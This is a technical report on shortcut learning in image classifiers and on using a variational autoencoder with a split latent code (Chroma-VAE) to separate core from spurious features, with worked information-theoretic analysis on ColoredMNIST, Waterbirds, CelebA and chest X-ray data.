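# Separating core from spurious features with a variational autoencoder in order to retrain a classifier

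## The problem, the measure of success and the variational autoencoder

Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier learns to rely on a property of its inputs that accompanies the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere. One remedy uses a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. If the misleading property is concentrated in one part of the code, a new classifier can learn from the rest. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known version of this idea.

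The failure is easiest to see in chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in them. The share of images with a pneumonia diagnosis was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in the Indiana University network. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, already gives an AUC of 0.861 on the joint Mount Sinai and NIH test set.

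The pneumonia network was not given the hospital each image came from, but the hospital can be identified from the image itself. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Some of the evidence was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Painting over the tokens would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

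Zech and colleagues also deliberately varied the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the trained network scored 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The evidence for the drop in Indiana is weaker than the evidence for the rise at the original hospitals, which is strong, because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals around its two scores overlap.

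### Features, groups and worst-group accuracy

A core feature is a property of the input that is relevant to the label wherever the classifier is used, such as a cloudy area in the lung. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but not in general, as the marks of a particular hospital do. The two differ in whether they still predict the label on other data, which the pixels don't show. Telling them apart therefore requires knowledge from outside the training set, which is why Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, insist on a human judge. An environment is a source of training data, such as one hospital, and the link between the label and the spurious feature varies in strength from one environment to another.

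Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. Rare examples have little weight in that average, so a classifier that relies on a spurious feature has a low loss if that feature predicts the right label for 95% of the training set.

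Seeing such failures requires splitting up the test results. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) split them into groups of examples that share the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two values make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Conflicting examples are the training examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

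Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for this kind of measurement. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in the training set 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The group sizes below are from *ExMap* (2024). The last column is for a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

| Label | Background | Training images | Accuracy from background alone |
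|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 100% |
| All images | | 4,795 | 95% |

So a classifier can ignore the bird, get all 240 conflicting examples wrong, and still be 95% accurate. Real networks do better, but they can also be much less accurate on some groups than on average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network by ERM, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Its training accuracy was 100% in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but what it learned from those 56 images did not carry over to new ones.

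In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often over land and over water, so the background-only classifier would have an unweighted average accuracy of 50%. Sagawa and colleagues reweight their test average to match the skewed training set.

Many remedies work by giving the conflicting examples more influence. For example, Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. These remedies can't help when the training set is fully correlated, because it has no conflicting examples. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, argue that this happens often in medical imaging, where researchers pool data from institutions with different protocols. Something close to this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. Müller and colleagues report that developers took positive and negative chest X-rays from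 different sources, and that most of the resulting models picked up systematic differences between the sources, such as the patient's pose.

### ColoredMNIST and the other standard datasets

ColoredMNIST is the small, artificial dataset on which most of the ideas in this field get their first trial. It starts from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives the recipe:

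1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which serves for both training and scoring.
3. Pick a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, and then swap it with probability 0.1 in the training data and 0.9 in the test data.

Colour therefore agrees with the final label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. The original version has two training environments, with 80% and 90% agreement. Yang and colleagues keep only the 90% one because their method does not use environments.

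The second step limits any classifier that uses shape alone to 75% accuracy, because it flips labels at random with the same probability regardless of the digit or its shape. A classifier that identifies every digit correctly can always recover the preliminary label, but that label matches the final one in only 75% of cases.

A classifier with access to colour can do better in training. Suppose the shape indicates label 0 and the colour indicates label 1. Label 1 is right if the colour is faithful and the label was flipped, which has probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Label 0 is right if the colour was swapped and the label was not flipped, which has probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Label 1 is three times as likely, so the most accurate possible rule on the training distribution follows colour whenever the two disagree. This means it always predicts the label that the colour indicates, and it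 is right 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the dataset to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and gets the same result for ERM, which is wrong on 90% of cases once the link between colour and label has reversed. The ERM network that Yang and colleagues trained on actual images scored 87.8% on data like the training set and 17.8% on the reversed data.

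In practice, the reference point is a little below 75%. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% test accuracy. The equivalent black-and-white baseline of Yang and colleagues reached 65.6%. It looks undertrained, so beating it is less of an achievement.

ColoredMNIST is also unusual because its spurious feature is more reliable in training than its core feature, so even a perfect ERM learner with unlimited data would use colour. In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, while the background matches it only 95% of the time. An ideal learner would therefore use the bird, but networks fail because the background is easier to learn and few training images show a bird against a conflicting background.

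CelebA is a collection of real photographs of celebrities. The task is to predict whether the hair is blond or dark, and gender is the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With ERM, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Yang and colleagues make the task harder by deleting both minority groups, so that hair color and gender are fully correlated. Their CelebA results are therefore not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

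Camelyon17 is the closest dataset to the hospital problem. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts in data, contains small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumour tissue in patches from hospitals absent from training. The hospitals probably differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. Camelyon17 is much larger than Waterbirds, with 455,954 patches according to *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), and it is usually scored by average accuracy at the unseen hospital, not worst-group accuracy.

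### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that train together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, made the code random. This puts a measurable penalty on every piece of information in the code, and the method depends on that penalty.

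For an image x, the encoder outputs two numbers for each dimension of the code: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they define a Gaussian distribution over possible codes, written q(z | x). The model then draws a code:

z = μ + σ × ε

where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Because the randomness sits in ε, outside the encoder, gradients can pass through μ and σ, and ordinary gradient descent can train the encoder and the decoder at once. The decoder takes z and outputs a distribution p(x | z) over images, whose mean serves as the reconstruction. The last ingredient is the prior p(z), the distribution of codes before anyone has looked at an image. Kingma and Welling use a standard normal in every dimension.

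Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the real images. That calls for an integral over all possible codes, which is intractable for a neural decoder. Kingma and Welling maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the reconstruction term, measures how probable the decoder makes the original image, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution for this image and the prior. A KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The bound holds because log p(x) equals the ELBO plus another KL divergence, between q(z | x) and the true distribution of codes given the image. *An Introduction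 to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that this gap shrinks as the encoder better approximates the true distribution.

For Gaussians the KL term has a simple form. Each dimension of the code contributes

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for an image, the dimension's KL contribution is zero. A dimension with those values for every image passes only noise to the decoder, and *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes it as having zero capacity. To carry information, a dimension needs means that differ between images, or a small σ so that the decoder can distinguish nearby means, and both increase the KL contribution. An image with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 in some dimension adds about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Training favours such values only where they improve the reconstruction by at least as much. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust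 Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) classifies a dimension as informative if its average KL contribution exceeds a small threshold.

Many models multiply the KL term by a weight β:

E[log p(x | z)] − β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ELBO. A larger β penalises information in z more heavily, which pushes every q(z | x) towards the prior, so z keeps only the information that helps reconstruction most. The original purpose was to obtain a disentangled code, in which separate dimensions hold separate properties such as colour and shape. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reviews this work.

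Raising β did not help Yang and colleagues, although it seems suited to a search for spurious features. On ColoredMNIST, their final classifier, which works from part of the code, scored 72.4% at test with β = 1, 62.8% with β = 10 and 49.4%, no better than guessing, with β = 100. They conjecture that β cannot separate colour from shape because both correlate with the label and hence with each other. A simpler explanation seems to fit better, namely that the larger β apparently removed the shape of the digit from the classifier's input. On data like the training set, the same three classifiers scored 72.5%, 63.1% and 50.6%, almost exactly their test scores. If their inputs had contained colour, they would have scored much higher on this data than at test.

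An ordinary VAE does not protect a classifier against shortcuts either, even though it has to store both shape and colour to rebuild the image. Yang and colleagues trained one on ColoredMNIST without labels, then trained a classifier on its entire code. The classifier scored 11.4% at test because it relied on colour.

The method therefore splits the code into a shortcut part, z1, and a kept part, z2, and the decoder rebuilds the image from both. During training, the label loss applies only to z1. This should move the easiest predictor of the label into z1 and leave much of the image's other content in z2. A new classifier then learns to predict the label from z2.

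## Deciding whether the spurious feature can be separated

Because both features predict the label, the label loss alone cannot ensure that z1 takes the spurious feature and leaves the core feature for z2. The outcome depends on the data, and four conditions matter:

1. The spurious feature takes little information to store.
2. It predicts the label well enough that a small code will hold it in preference to other things.
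3. Once z1 holds the spurious feature, the core feature would hardly lower the label loss any further.
4. The VAE reconstructs the core feature, so that a new classifier can find it in z2.

Yang and colleagues' experiments support two of the conditions: that the spurious feature takes little capacity to store and that it has predictive power. The evidence for the other two conditions comes mostly from cases where their method did less well.

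### A shortcut that is cheap and predictive

The experiments use the hair-colour task from CelebA with an artificial shortcut. Yang and colleagues pasted a 10 × 10 pixel blue square onto 90% of the blond faces and none of the others.

They trained an ordinary classifier on these images, froze it, and then trained a decoder to rebuild each image from the classifier's hidden layer. The decoder could reproduce only what the hidden layer had kept. It reproduced the blue square sharply and the rest of the picture less faithfully. Faces with the square came out worst, and all looked much the same, whoever was in the original. This makes sense if the classifier keeps only the information that helps it predict the label. When the square is present, it settles the label and the classifier can ignore the rest of the image, but a face without a square could still be blond, so the classifier has to use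 other features.

In a second experiment, they trained three classifiers with a narrow hidden layer, or bottleneck, of 4, 32 or 128 units. They then used Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions that contribute most to a network's output. As the bottleneck got larger, the heat became less concentrated on the blue square and spread to other parts of the image.

Both results fit the idea that a small code stores the shortcut first, but the evidence is only visual. The heatmaps cover a single test image, and they show which parts of the image affect the network's output without measuring how many bits it stores. The blue square is also about as easy to encode as a shortcut can be. Its size, colour and position never change, so one bit (present or absent) is enough to redraw it exactly. The colour of a digit in ColoredMNIST is just as easy to encode.

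The background in Waterbirds is harder to separate. Only whether it shows land or water correlates with the label, but the decoder has to reconstruct the actual trees or waves. If z1 holds only the land-or-water distinction, the rest of the scenery goes into z2, and a new classifier can predict land or water from it. Information about the spurious feature that remains in z2, the part that is kept, is called leakage. Yang and colleagues mention Waterbirds backgrounds as a shortcut that may hold too much information for their method. Hospital marks in chest X-rays may be a similar case, since Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of the image. Making z1 large enough to hold all this information risks letting in the core feature too.

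A network's strong reliance on a shortcut does not prove that the shortcut takes little information to store. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, every image contained a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and the size of each shape set its availability. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour indicated the label less reliably. A large background can therefore be easy for a classifier to use even if a VAE needs a lot of information to store it.

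Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models had little of this bias, that a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and that depth strengthened it. A VAE's encoder is a deep nonlinear network, so it probably has the same bias. This helps with separating the spurious feature, because z1 may encode an available shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label better.

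If the shortcut is neither predictive nor available enough, the autoencoder can reverse the split, putting the core feature in z1 and leaving the shortcut in z2. The new classifier then learns from the shortcut, which would be worse than ordinary training.

The known shortcut is not always the latent dimension that best predicts the label. Müller and colleagues trained VAEs without labels on six datasets, then ranked the dimensions of each code by two measures of how well they predicted the label: how far apart the classes lay along a dimension, and how much weight a linear classifier gave it. On ColoredMNIST, the colour dimension ranked first out of 32 on both measures. On CelebA, however, gender ranked third on both, and on Waterbirds the background ranked second on one and third on the other.

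### What the core feature adds

How strongly the label loss draws the core feature into z1 depends on how much information the core feature adds about the label beyond what the shortcut provides. Yang and colleagues do not calculate this added information, but for ColoredMNIST it follows from the flip rates. The figures below are this report's own calculations and assume that the two labels are equally common.

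Such a label carries 1 bit of uncertainty. A two-valued feature that agrees with the label with probability p, whichever label it is, removes

I = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives 0.531 bits of information about the label. Shape agrees 75% of the time, which gives 0.189 bits. Colour and shape point to the same label in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of images, so they share 1 − H(0.7) = 0.119 bits. Since their errors are independent given the label, together they give 0.531 + 0.189 − 0.119 = 0.601 bits.

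Shape therefore adds only 0.070 bits of information about the label beyond what colour provides, and this changes only the confidence of the prediction. A shape that agrees with the colour raises the certainty from 90% to 96%, and one that disagrees lowers it to 75%. The best rule is still to follow colour in both cases, so the best possible accuracy stays at 90%.

A core feature that fixes the label is a different matter. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, as the background does in Waterbirds. The shortcut then gives 0.714 bits and the core feature supplies the missing 0.286, about four times as much as shape adds in ColoredMNIST. It also raises the best accuracy from 95% to 100%. The label loss therefore pulls the core feature into z1 too. (With the real Waterbirds counts, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, the bird adds 0.243 bits.)

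| Training set, with balanced labels | Shortcut alone | Core alone | Both | Added by core | Best accuracy, shortcut alone → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 0.531 | 0.189 | 0.601 | 0.070 | 90% → 90% |
| Core fixes the label, shortcut agrees 95% | 0.714 | 1 | 1 | 0.286 | 95% → 100% |
| Blue square on 90% of blond faces | 0.758 | 1 | 1 | 0.242 | 95% → 100% |
| Fully correlated, core fixes the label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% → 100% |

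The row for the blue square suggests that z1 should also pick up some hair colour, and Yang and colleagues found signs of this. They tested their classifiers on faces where only the people who were not blond had the square. An ordinary classifier scored 4.5%, their classifier on z2 scored 87.2%, and a classifier trained without the shortcut scored 92.1%. They conclude that z1 mainly stored the square but also took some useful features away from z2. The loss was about five points, so a core feature that adds a quarter of a bit does not ruin the method when the shortcut is this easy to encode.

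Keeping the core feature, shape, out of z1 relies on z1 being small. The ELBO does not inherently penalize storing the shape in z1 more than in z2, since both parts have the same prior and the decoder uses both. If the VAE has to store the shape anyway and z1 has enough room, it could store the shape there and reduce the label loss by those 0.070 bits without worsening the ELBO. When z1 has only a few dimensions, packing more properties into it requires finer distinctions along each one, which raises the KL term.

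In a fully correlated training set, the core feature adds no information about the label beyond what the spurious feature provides, so the label loss does not push it into z1. Yang and colleagues argue on similar grounds that their method does better when the correlation is stronger, although they compare different datasets and do not vary the correlation within one. But if the core feature also determines the label, the spurious feature adds nothing to it either. Which feature ends up in z1 then depends entirely on which takes less capacity to store and is easier to extract.

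### Whether the VAE keeps the core feature

A VAE encodes whatever helps it reconstruct the pixels. A faint shadow on a lung changes few pixels, and only slightly, so omitting it barely reduces reconstruction quality. If the VAE omits it, a classifier trained on z2 can be useless even without the shortcut, because z2 doesn't contain the shadow.

The evidence for this comes from 20,000 chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues assembled from two sources in roughly equal numbers. In one source, 90% of the images were negative for pneumonia, and in the other, 90% were positive. An ordinary classifier was right 85.0% of the time on average but only 10.3% of the time on the worst group. Their classifier on z2 scored 59.9% on average and 57.8% on the worst group. These similarly low scores are what one would expect if it could no longer distinguish the sources and could not detect much pneumonia either.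 Yang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the VAE's failure to capture some of the relevant detail.

They may be right that the VAE lost the detail, but their scores would also fit if the signs of pneumonia had gone into z1. Knowing the source leaves up to 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the label in this dataset, more than in any row of the table except ColoredMNIST, where shape can remove only a little of it. Encoding the signs of pneumonia in z1, which had 64 of the 128 dimensions, could therefore have reduced the label loss considerably. A classifier trained on the entire code, using images from a single source, could help distinguish the two explanations. If it cannot detect pneumonia, the VAE has probably lost the detail. If it can, and a classifier on z2 cannot, the detail is in z1.

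### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

These conditions matter partly because a VAE cannot, without further assumptions, discover the true factors behind the images, such as colour and shape, and give each its own dimension. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved this.

Their theorem concerns a code z with at least two dimensions that are statistically independent. For such a code, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet every dimension of f(z) depends on every dimension of z (almost everywhere). If one decoder produces images from z, another can produce the same images from f(z) by first inverting f. The two models generate the same distribution of images, so no method that uses only images can determine which code is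 the true one.

Two Gaussian factors make this concrete. Let a set the colour of a digit and b its slant, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Now define

a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2

These are also independent and standard normal, but changing a′ alone alters both colour and slant. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this problem remains even with infinite data.

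Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They leave open whether the task is possible in practice, since real images have structure that a suitable model could exploit, but the assumptions have to suit both the model and the data.

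The theorem does not apply directly to a split code, since the label loss treats z1 and z2 differently. But this loss only requires z1 to predict the label, which z1 can do by encoding colour, shape or a mixture of the two. The conditions about storage and label information are extra assumptions that are supposed to make z1 encode colour.

More recently, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proved that the factors can be recovered without labels, up to their order and scale, under two main assumptions and some technical ones. First, at every point, changing one factor must change the image in a direction perpendicular to the change from any other factor. Second, every combination of factor values must be possible, though some can be rare. The factors may be correlated.

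Simon and colleagues argue that ordinary VAEs partly meet the right-angle requirement because their encoders use separate noise for each dimension. When they used more flexible noise instead, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on one set of synthetic images and from 0.19 to 0.10 on another.

This is encouraging for datasets with some conflicting examples. A fully correlated training set, such as one with no blond men, does not meet the requirement about combinations. The proof also assumes that the factors vary continuously, so it does not cover a colour that is either red or green.

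Even when a model encodes the shortcut in the intended latent dimensions, information about it can remain in the others. The KL term limits the information in the noisy code z, but the new classifier of Yang and colleagues takes the noiseless mean μ as input. Suppose one dimension of z2 has σ = 1 and a mean of 0.1 for red digits and −0.1 for green ones. This adds only 0.005 nats per image to the KL term, and the noise makes the difference nearly useless to the decoder. A classifier that uses the mean can still separate the two colours perfectly.

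Locatello and colleagues saw a related gap between codes and means. As they strengthened the penalties, the dimensions of the noisy codes generally became less correlated, while those of the means generally became more correlated. This gap may also explain why Pal and colleagues found that the shortcut in the part Chroma-VAE keeps was scaled down but not removed. They say that core and spurious features are rarely separable.

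### Why correlation makes it harder

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues is about independent factors, for which a code that mixes the factors is as good as one that separates them. A spurious feature is by definition correlated with the label in training, and therefore usually with the core feature. When the two features are correlated, a code that mixes them achieves a better ELBO than one that separates them.

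Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that when the true factors are correlated, a model with an independent prior, such as the standard normal, can match the distribution of the images exactly only if its code mixes the factors. A code that separated them would generate their combinations in the wrong proportions. In ColoredMNIST, shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% of training images, but a model with one independent dimension for each would make them agree only 50% of the time. By the same calculation as before, this mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood by at least 0.119 bits per image, which is the information that shape and colour share. In a fully correlated training set with balanced labels, the minimum is one bit.

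A tenth of a bit is a weak incentive, and experiments by Träuble and colleagues suggest that weak correlations do little harm. They trained VAEs on computer-drawn scenes in which object size was correlated with viewing angle, and scored how hard the two were to separate in the latent code. The score was 0.08 without correlation, 0.13 with the weakest correlation and 0.38 with the strongest. On two other datasets the increase was much smaller, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

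When the two factors were strongly correlated, one dimension typically followed their shared rise and fall, and another followed deviations from that pattern. This would be a problem for a split code because the shared pattern predicts the label, so z1 would encode it along with part of the core feature. Müller and colleagues saw something similar in COVID-19 X-rays, where a single dimension could change both the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs.

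Forcing the two parts of the code to be independent does not help. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, proved that if two factors are correlated and their parts of the code are independent, at least one part must lack some information about its factor, even when every image is labeled for both factors. If each part identified its factor completely, the parts would be as correlated as the factors.

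Funke and colleagues illustrate the effect of forcing independence with a small linear problem in which two factors have a correlation of 0.8. A plain regression explained 91.9% of the variance on data like the training set and 87.6% once the correlation was gone. Forcing independence reduced these figures to 69.8% and 65.0%. Requiring independence only among examples with the same value of a factor gave 90.9% in both cases. They warn that the ELBO encourages the harmful unconditional kind of independence between all dimensions, and they avoided VAEs for that reason.

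Their remedy needs labels for the factors, and it can fail even with them. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, consider correlations within a single label value. In their example, a dataset of people walking and running, some users stroll and others walk briskly, so pace is correlated with the user even among the walking examples. Making the code for the activity independent of the user among these examples would erase information about pace, which helps to tell brisk walking from running. The same could happen if one hospital saw mostly severe pneumonia and another mostly mild cases.

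Another option is to drop the requirement that features be independent and require only that every combination of their values be possible. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass but could stand on sand, in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*. They add a penalty that encourages every pair of code values to be possible together, and report relative improvements of up to 61% in a standard disentanglement score.

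*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) also avoids the independence assumption, and its score on the same kind of test fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when factors were correlated. However, such scores average over all factors, and Träuble and colleagues found that this average can hide one badly mixed pair. A high score could therefore hide the mixing of a core feature with its shortcut.

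A little outside information can make the factors much easier to separate. Träuble and colleagues used the factor values for 100 images to correct a trained code, which cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Their simplest correction can fail for factors without a natural order, such as colours. Roth and colleagues note that pairs of related images or extra variables can provably make the factors recoverable, and the environment of each image may serve as such a variable.

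### Questions to ask of a dataset

- **Could a few numbers redraw the spurious feature?** A colour or a fixed mark passes this test. A landscape, or a scanner's traces all over an image, does not, and leakage into z2 is likely.
- **How well does the spurious feature predict the label?** A few hundred images with known values of the feature give a rough estimate. If nobody knows what the shortcut is, one can train a plain VAE, rank its dimensions as Müller and colleagues did, and look at what the top three change in the image. A weak shortcut may leave the core feature in z1.
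- **How much would the core feature add?** If the labels are clean, the answer is all the uncertainty that the shortcut leaves. Near zero is good. At a quarter of a bit or more, z1 has to be small, and some loss of the core feature is likely.
- **Does the code contain the core feature?** A classifier trained on the whole code should predict the label among images that share one value of the spurious feature. If it fails, a different split won't help. A fully correlated training set does not allow this test, because all such images have the same label.
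- **Do all combinations of label and spurious feature occur?** If some are missing, the data cannot show which feature is the core one, and a person has to decide by looking at what each part of the code contains.

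## Training the first model with a split latent code

Yang and colleagues train Chroma-VAE in two stages. After the first, they freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on z2. If z2 still encodes the shortcut when the first stage ends, the new classifier can use it.

### The loss and its gradients

One first chooses how many dimensions the code has and what share of them belongs to z1. A training step then runs like this:

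1. The encoder turns each image in the batch into a random code, as in any VAE. The first dimensions of the code are z1 and the rest are z2.
2. The decoder rebuilds the image from z1 and z2 together.
3. A small classifier, the label head, predicts the label from z1 alone.
4. One gradient step on the total loss updates the encoder, the decoder and the label head.

After the first stage, Yang and colleagues throw the label head away.

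For an image x with label y, the loss is

L(x, y) = −ELBO(x) + λ × CE(y, z1)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability that the label head gives to the correct label, and λ is its weight. The signs in the published formula are unclear, but training minimises L, so only this combination rewards both good reconstructions and correct labels. The encoder adds independent noise to each dimension and the prior treats the dimensions as independent, so the KL term splits into one cost for each part of the code:

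L(x, y) = −E[log p(x | z1, z2)] + KL₁ + KL₂ + λ × CE(y, z1)

The gradients of the four terms go to different places:

| Term | Decoder | Label head | Encoder, through z1 | Encoder, through z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | yes | no | yes | yes |
| KL₁ | no | no | yes | no |
| KL₂ | no | no | no | yes |
| λ × CE | no | yes | yes | no |

The last row is a simplification, because z1 and z2 share most of the encoder. In the ColoredMNIST model, two convolutional layers feed every μ and σ in the code. The label loss doesn't update the weights that compute z2 from those layers, but it does train the layers themselves to extract colour better, which if anything makes colour easier to encode in z2. The decoder can push colour out of z2, because once it gets the colour from z1, having it in z2 as well no longer improves the reconstruction.

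### Why z2 should leave the shortcut out

Methods that split a latent code usually penalize statistical dependence between the parts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists mutual information, distance correlation and kernel-based measures among the usual choices for measuring this dependence. Chroma-VAE has no such penalty, and no term in its loss forbids storing the shortcut in z2. The method relies on the loss to discourage a second copy of the shortcut, which would increase the KL term and hardly improve the reconstruction.

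The colour of a digit shows how large this waste is. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* treats the average KL term as an upper limit on the information a code can carry about the image, and each part's KL term limits that part in the same way. If red and green are equally common, a part that identifies the colour without error carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (one bit), so its KL term is at least 0.69. The table adds the label loss for λ = 1, assuming that the label head can use only colour.

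| Where the code holds colour | KL cost, at least | Label loss, at best | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 only | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| z2 only | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Both | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.71 |

The decoder can reproduce the colour equally well whether it is encoded in z1, z2 or both. The label loss is lower when z1 encodes the colour, and the KL term is lower when the colour is encoded only once, so the best solution encodes it in z1 only.

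A Gaussian code can't quite reach the minimum of 0.69. Suppose one dimension has mean +m for red digits and −m for green ones, with the same σ for both, and let r = m/σ. The larger r is, the more rarely the noise makes a red digit look green. For a given r, the cheapest choice of m and σ costs

KL = ½ × ln(1 + r²)

Limiting confusion between the colours to 1% of cases requires r = 2.33 and a KL divergence of 0.93 nats. Reducing it to 0.1% requires r = 3.09 and a KL divergence of 1.18 nats.

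The formula also shows why two copies are wasteful even when neither is perfect. If z1 and z2 each hold a noisy copy of the colour, the decoder can combine them into an estimate as good as a single copy whose r² is the sum of the two. With r² = 5 in each part, the two copies use 1.79 nats in total, while one dimension with r² = 10 gives an equally good estimate using 1.20 nats.

*Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) finds the same preference in a small linear model. Two of the model's latent variables affect the data in the same direction, and the weights can split this effect between them in any proportion without changing the likelihood. But the variational bound is highest when one variable produces the whole effect and the other's approximate posterior matches the prior.

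One can also view the increase in the KL term as a mild version of the penalty for dependence that other methods add, because two parts that both hold the colour predict each other, while the prior assumes that they are independent. But the KL term applies to everything in z1. If some of the digit's shape gets into z1, the KL term also pushes that part of the shape out of z2, where the final classifier needs it.

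### When the pressure is weak

The argument applies to the best possible solution, which training may not reach. It is also weak for faint traces of colour. For small r the penalty is about r²/2, so halving a trace cuts its penalty to a quarter, and the pressure to remove the trace fades long before it is gone. As the last section explained, a classifier that uses the noiseless means can still recover the colour from such a trace. This is probably the most serious weakness, since it doesn't depend on a bad setting or an awkward dataset.

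The copy of the colour in z1 may also be too noisy for the decoder. Take a digit with 100 bright pixels, each with a red value and a green value between 0 and 1. Drawing it in the wrong colour makes both values wrong by 1 in every bright pixel, which adds 100 nats to the reconstruction loss if the decoder is Gaussian with variance 1. If z1 gives the wrong colour for 1% of digits, the average added loss is about 1 nat (slightly less if the decoder mixes the colours when z1 is ambiguous), and a second copy in z2 can then reduce the reconstruction loss by more than it adds to the KL term. Making the copy in z1 more precise adds less to the KL term, because going from 1% errors to 0.1% adds only 0.25 nats. The copy in z2 should therefore shrink again as z1 gets more precise, but it may survive if training stops early or if z1 holds too much other information to store the colour precisely.

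A small KL weight β has a similar effect, because a second bit adds β × 0.69 nats to the loss, which is 0.07 nats at β = 0.1. In the linear model of *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023), a surplus latent variable stays active and fits the background noise whenever the KL weight is below the noise level.

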